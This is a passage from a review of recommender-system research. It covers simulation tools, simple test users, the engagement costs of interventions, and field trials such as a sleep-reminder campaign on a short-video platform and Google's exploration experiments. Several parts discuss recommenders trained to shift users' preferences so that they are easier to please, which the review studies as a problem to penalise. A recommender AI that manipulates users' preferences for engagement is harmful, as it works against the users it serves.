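The group offered T-RECS, an open-source simulator, as a common tool. Of the 15 earlier simulation studies they surveyed, 12 had used custom software. With a common tool, researchers can publish code that others recognise and change one assumption while leaving the rest alone. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021), a position paper, describes such controlled comparisons as a main reason to simulate.

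Lucherini and colleagues used T-RECS to change how the catalogue grows in an experiment by Chaney's team. New items always came from the same distribution in the original experiment, but in the T-RECS version they come from creators who start with a broad range and shift towards whatever users picked in the latest step. The average creator produced a narrower range of items over time under every recommender, including the random one, and the effect was stronger under the popularity and social recommenders.

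This change also exposed a limit of the Jaccard index. Suppose two users are each loyal to a different creator, and the two creators become more alike. The users still share no items, so the index stays at zero even though they now watch similar things. Lucherini and colleagues therefore measured the distance between users' average items. They conclude that users became more alike, but they report that the distance increased, which would mean users grew further apart.

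A growing catalogue could also be a weaker remedy if creators adapt. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in a new item is independent of her interest in old ones. Researchers have yet to test what happens when creators copy what she already watches, but her old interests might carry over to the new items, which would then do less to interrupt the drift.

Besides T-RECS, researchers have tested and used the simulation environments RecSim NG, Siren, RecoGym, RecLab and SMORES, according to *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026). Shared software makes a simulation easier to repeat and check, but it can't show that real users behave like the simulated ones. If many researchers kept the same default choice model, their results could agree because they shared the same mistake. RecLab's creators warn in *Do Offline Metrics Predict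 Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) that success in simulation doesn't justify claims about real platforms, though they expect simulations to catch many problems before a system goes live.

How much realism a simulation needs depends on its purpose, as Winecoff and colleagues illustrate with two older models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would improve the water supply. The model, calibrated with measurements from the bay, indicated that the dam would not help and would do serious ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembles no real city, but its simplicity makes it clear that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

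Most tests of remedies are meant to find out whether an intervention would work, as the bay model was, but they use simulators closer to Schelling's. These simulators can show that a remedy works through a certain mechanism, but without calibration they can't show that the mechanism is strong enough to matter on a real service.

### Deliberately simple users

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues argue that a realistic user model is at least as hard to build as a good recommender. They instead use simple test users, each designed to reveal something about the system. The "lazy" user always takes the first item, the "uniform" user picks at random, and the "ranked" user favours items near the top. Another user chooses according to one attribute of the items, such as popularity. The researcher sets the strength of this preference, $\alpha$,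 and a negative $\alpha$ makes the user avoid the attribute.

The first three simulated users have no tastes, so if their recommendations become more popular, the recommender must be responsible. Yao and colleagues tried them on a large commercial recommender with millions of items, starting each user with one random item, which on average was more popular than half of the catalogue. The item the uniform user picked from the first list was already 33.5 percentage points higher in the popularity ranking. After 50 steps, the uniform user's picks were at the 83rd percentile, and those of the lazy and ranked users were at the 80th. Nearly all of the increase happened at the first step, and the choice rule made little difference to the final popularity.

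In a second test, on MovieLens 1M, the popularity of recommended films also jumped at the first step but then declined over 150 steps. Mansoury and colleagues had found that it kept rising on the same dataset. One likely reason for the difference is that Mansoury's team retrained the recommender after every round, while Yao and colleagues updated each user's profile and left the model unchanged. Users in the Yao team's test also never got the same film twice, so the most popular films gradually ran out.

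Researchers could fill much of the empty choice column in the table by testing a re-ranker or an exploration rule against each test user of this kind. If a remedy worked for the random user but failed for the lazy one, it would depend on people looking beyond the first item. Yao and colleagues audited only recommenders without remedies. They also did not retrain the models, so their runs leave out the part of the loop that passes through the training data.

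## What the interventions cost in engagement, in simulation and in field experiments

An intervention that works in simulation may still reduce engagement by more than a platform is willing to accept. Few of the simulation studies report this loss directly. The table lists the available figures, with percentages calculated from published results where necessary.

| Intervention | Study | What counts as engagement | Compared with | Change |
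|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random display | Jiang and colleagues | Clicks | No comparison | Not measured |
| xQuAD and calibration | Holzleitner and colleagues | One pick per user per round, by design | Same algorithm without re-ranking | Not measured |
| Ranking items within their genre | Anwar and colleagues | Utility of consumed items | Ordinary consumption-based recommenders | Close to zero |
| Propensity weighting (CAFL) | Krauth and colleagues | None | Same model without weights | Not measured |
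| Entropy term (DORL) | Gao and colleagues | Total reward per session | Same training without the term (MOPO) | +79% |
| Entropy term (DORL) | Gao and colleagues | Reward per round | Same training without the term (MOPO) | −14% |
| Context swapping | Farquhar and colleagues | Share of readers who pick the top article | Same training without swapping | Lower at first, higher later |
| Path-specific objective | Farquhar and colleagues | Share of readers who pick the top article | Ordinary objective | Little change |
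| Penalised long-horizon training | Carroll and colleagues | Summed value of chosen items | Unpenalised long-horizon training | −30% |
| Penalised long-horizon training | Carroll and colleagues | Summed value of chosen items | Unpenalised myopic training | −7.5% |
| Penalised myopic training | Carroll and colleagues | Summed value of chosen items | Unpenalised myopic training | +9% |
| Harm penalty, science fiction | Chee and colleagues | Probability of a click | Policy that treats preferences as fixed | +8% |
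| Random films for language-model users | Wang and colleagues | Satisfaction from 1 to 10 | No random films | Lower, plotted only |
| Promoting empathetic posts | Larooij and Törnberg | Share of opportunities to follow someone that agents took | Unmodified platform | −14% |

Jiang and colleagues did not report clicks, so there is no engagement figure for random display, but their model implies that it would get about half as many clicks as the Oracle.

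### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The two DORL rows describe the same recommender in the same simulator. They differ because users stayed longer but got less from each video. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the simulated users could not leave, so an intervention that kept people from leaving would not have scored higher for doing so.

Even within one simulator, the percentage loss can depend on where the scale starts. Item values in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues run from −1 to 1, and the total over ten steps was 7.49 for unpenalised long-horizon training and 5.28 for penalised training, a loss of 30 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same behaviour would give totals of 8.75 and 7.64, a loss of 13 per cent. Percentages of clicks or hours of use mean more because those quantities have a natural zero.

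### How the comparison sets the price

The 30 per cent loss applies to a platform that already runs an unpenalised long-horizon recommender, and the 7.5 per cent loss applies to a platform switching from a myopic recommender.

Which figure matters more depends on what platforms use now. Carroll and colleagues describe optimisation for long-term engagement as a growing trend and mention work by YouTube and Meta that led to significant gains in practice. For companies like these, 30 per cent is the more relevant figure, at least in this simulator. The result for the penalised myopic recommender also depends on the comparison. It got 9 per cent more engagement than the unpenalised myopic recommender but 17 per cent less than the unpenalised long-horizon one.

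DORL's total reward was 44 per cent below that of the recommender that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true rewards. No platform could run that recommender, but the gap shows how much engagement better predictions might have added.

### Immediate and later costs

At first, the penalty on preference shifts barely reduces engagement. At the first step, a user's current preferences are the same as her initial ones and the ones she would have under random recommendations, so the penalised objective is identical to plain engagement and diverges from it only once her preferences have moved. A penalised myopic recommender should therefore start with the same lists as an unpenalised one.

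For long-horizon recommenders, the penalty could raise engagement at first. Without it, they may recommend a worse match now to make the user easier to please later, and the penalty removes much of the benefit of doing so. The published totals combine all ten steps, so they don't show when the loss in engagement begins.

DORL reverses the order, because its gain appears only when users stay for more rounds. A short trial that measured the reward from each recommendation would therefore understate DORL's performance over a whole session, and it could make a penalty on preference shifts seem to cause almost no loss of engagement.

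Exploration can reduce or increase engagement. In the two-item example, it reduced clicks slightly before users' tastes had changed. Afterwards, it either reduced them further or increased them, depending on how users responded to repetition. Only an experiment on real users can show which response is more realistic, and it has to last long enough for both the users and the recommender to change.

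### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user gets about 400 videos, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

To reduce late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos, mostly under 30 seconds, that told viewers in a friendly way to go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these videos to a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its registered users and kept the other 90 per cent as the control group. Luo and colleagues studied 100,000 people from each group who had all been active on the first day.

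The promotion changed only the ranking score:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b.$$

The bonus $b$, whose size the platform did not disclose, applied to reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one. Reminders still had to compete with other videos, so only 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received at least one, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group.

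During the campaign, the treatment group's average daily use of the app was 2.18 per cent higher than the control group's, and its use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 per cent higher. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, a 2.18 per cent increase is a little over two minutes a day. The next table adds eight more weeks of data for both groups. Its campaign figures are slightly lower because they come from weekly totals.

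| Measure | Campaign week | Weeks 1–6 afterwards | Weeks 7–8 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total app use | +2.1% | +0.8% to +1.0% | No clear effect |
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +4.4% to +6.9% | +4.2%, then +3.6% |
| Watching live streams | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Nearly three-quarters of the extra late-night use over the nine weeks came after the campaign had ended, so a test that stopped with the campaign would have missed most of the effect. The lasting increase in total use is less certain, because each weekly estimate was only about two standard errors above zero, compared with four to eight for late-night use.

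These percentages average over everyone in the treatment group, including the four-fifths who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent among people who received a reminder because of the promotion, but this figure is probably too high. They divide the increase in these people's use by the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. If the people who received a reminder resembled the average night user, the increase would be closer to 60 per cent.

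The promotion may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

### Did the recommender learn from the reminders?

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some people would enjoy celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender used it to choose better videos even after the bonus had ended.

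Their model adds a threshold for updating. Let $m_0$ be the recommender's present estimate of how much a user likes a type of content, and $\theta$ the true value. New data move the estimate to

$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta,$$

where $\omega$ is larger when the data are more informative. Because retraining and changing a system have costs, the platform updates its policy only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold $\Delta_K$, that is, if $\omega\,|\theta-m_0| > \Delta_K$.

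Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true value is 0.6 and the threshold for a policy update is 0.1. If ordinary browsing gives $\omega = 0.1$, the estimate moves by only 0.04 and the policy stays the same. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, which is enough for an update. The recommender then keeps the new policy after the campaign ends, so a temporary change could have a lasting effect.

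The make-up of people's feeds did change in the eight weeks after the campaign. The share of recommendations going to games was 3.9 per cent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, while anime's share was 2.5 per cent higher and celebrity entertainment's 0.6 per cent higher. The share was 2.4 per cent lower for books, 1.8 per cent lower for cars and 1.3 per cent lower for current affairs. These percentages are relative to small shares, so games went from 3.92 per cent of the feed to about 4.07 per cent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain most.

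People also watched a larger proportion of what the app recommended in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly related to a category's connection with celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the videos did not simply advertise celebrity content, and suggest that the recommender became better at choosing videos within each category.

The evidence does not fully establish this explanation. If the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, we would expect celebrity entertainment to gain more than games. Feeds may instead have changed because people stayed up later. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so if it shows more games and anime at night, extra night-time use would increase their share even if the recommender had learned nothing new about its users. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour would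 help distinguish these explanations.

Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender's predictions would be least certain for them. The increase in the celebrity share was largest in the two groups just below the most exposed fifth, at 1.1 and 1.7 per cent, compared with about zero in the top fifth and 0.6 per cent in the two least exposed groups. But none of these differences was statistically significant.

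Random assignment makes it much more certain that the campaign itself increased use. But everyone's behaviour trains parts of the same recommender, so some of what it learned may also have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues expect this to make their estimates too low.

The simulation by Li and colleagues left open whether the effects of added content can outlast its promotion. In the experiment on this platform, both feeds and behaviour differed for weeks after the campaign. The experiment also gave a different result from RecAgent, where random films made simulated users less satisfied. The comparison is loose because the platform promoted professionally made videos with well-known people rather than choosing videos at random.

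Engagement rose, although this campaign was meant to reduce it. If people slept less as a result, the platform benefited at their expense, but Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being.

### Google's trials of exploration

Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) tested exploration directly in earlier experiments at Google, reported in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*. They question the common belief that exploration worsens the user's experience at first and helps only later, by improving the model. They argue that users themselves can benefit from exploration. Using offline analyses and live experiments, they related four aspects of recommendation quality to the rate at which casual users became core users. They linked serendipity, roughly surprising people with something they turn out to like, to a better long-term experience.

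A later paper, *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, by Chen and colleagues (2023), explains why ordinary trials can make exploration look worse than it is. These trials often find that exploration leaves engagement unchanged or lowers it. Suppose a platform shows unfamiliar videos to half of its users and discovers a very good one. It can then recommend that video to the other half as well. Both groups benefit from the discovery, but only the first loses engagement during the search, so comparing them shows the loss and hides much of the gain.

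Chen and colleagues therefore measured first how exploration changes the supply of content that the platform can usefully recommend, and then how that supply affects users. Their live experiments ran on one of the world's largest short-video platforms and included dedicated slots for exploration. In a four-week experiment, they removed part of the catalogue to estimate its value to users.

Chen and colleagues also tested exploration in the main ranking for six weeks, using a neural linear bandit, which fits a simple linear model to the features a neural network has learned. The linear model estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so the system can give uncertain items a better chance of being shown. They report a gain in the number of satisfied daily users, but only in a plot, so it can't be compared precisely with the simulated losses in engagement.

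These trials support the prediction that exploration can lower engagement at first and raise it later. They also reflect a benefit that the simulation by Jiang and colleagues could not include, because it had only one user. On a real platform, one person's reaction to a new item can help the recommender serve many others.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point, different for each user, beyond which more exploration no longer helps and may reduce engagement or relevance. If users do differ in this way, a platform that gives everyone the same amount of exploration may get a good average result while showing some people more unfamiliar content than they want.

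### Which simulated results have met real users

There is less field evidence on remedies that correct the data. Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues, at the fashion retailer Zalando, examine position bias, the tendency of items near the top of a list to attract more interactions because of their position. They report that correcting it does not always detectably improve relevance in the short term, but can spread interactions more evenly across products. This is relevant to propensity weighting, which corrects a related bias, but they did not test CAFL, so their results don't show how it would affect engagement. Stoecker and colleagues found only two studies that had tried reweighting on live users over repeated rounds.

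One simulated result looks doubtful in light of field experiments. Larooij and Törnberg found that their agents reposted about as often when posts from outside their network appeared in date order. Luo and colleagues, citing research by Allcott and others and by Guess and others, report that usage and engagement fell by roughly 20 to 50 per cent after much larger changes, such as leaving Facebook altogether or replacing its algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Larooij and Törnberg's agents could not show such a fall because the program fixed how active they were.

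The sleep-reminder and Google trials did not vary how often people saw the same kind of content, so they can't show whether real users would leave as abruptly as those in the DORL simulation. They also did not test calibration, context swapping or path-specific objectives.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns penalties on preference shifts. Carroll and colleagues tested theirs only in a simulator built to reward manipulation, and the field experiments described here tested nothing similar. If changing people's preferences increases engagement less on a real platform than in the simulator, a penalty should reduce engagement less there, but there would also be less manipulation to prevent.

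A platform could estimate this loss of engagement by randomly assigning users to its present recommender or a penalised version for several months. It could then test whether preferences had changed by showing both groups the same lists, so that differences in their choices would not simply reflect differences in what they were shown. A third group with a random feed would provide the natural baseline without a learned model, but those users would get poor recommendations for months, and some would probably leave before the end.
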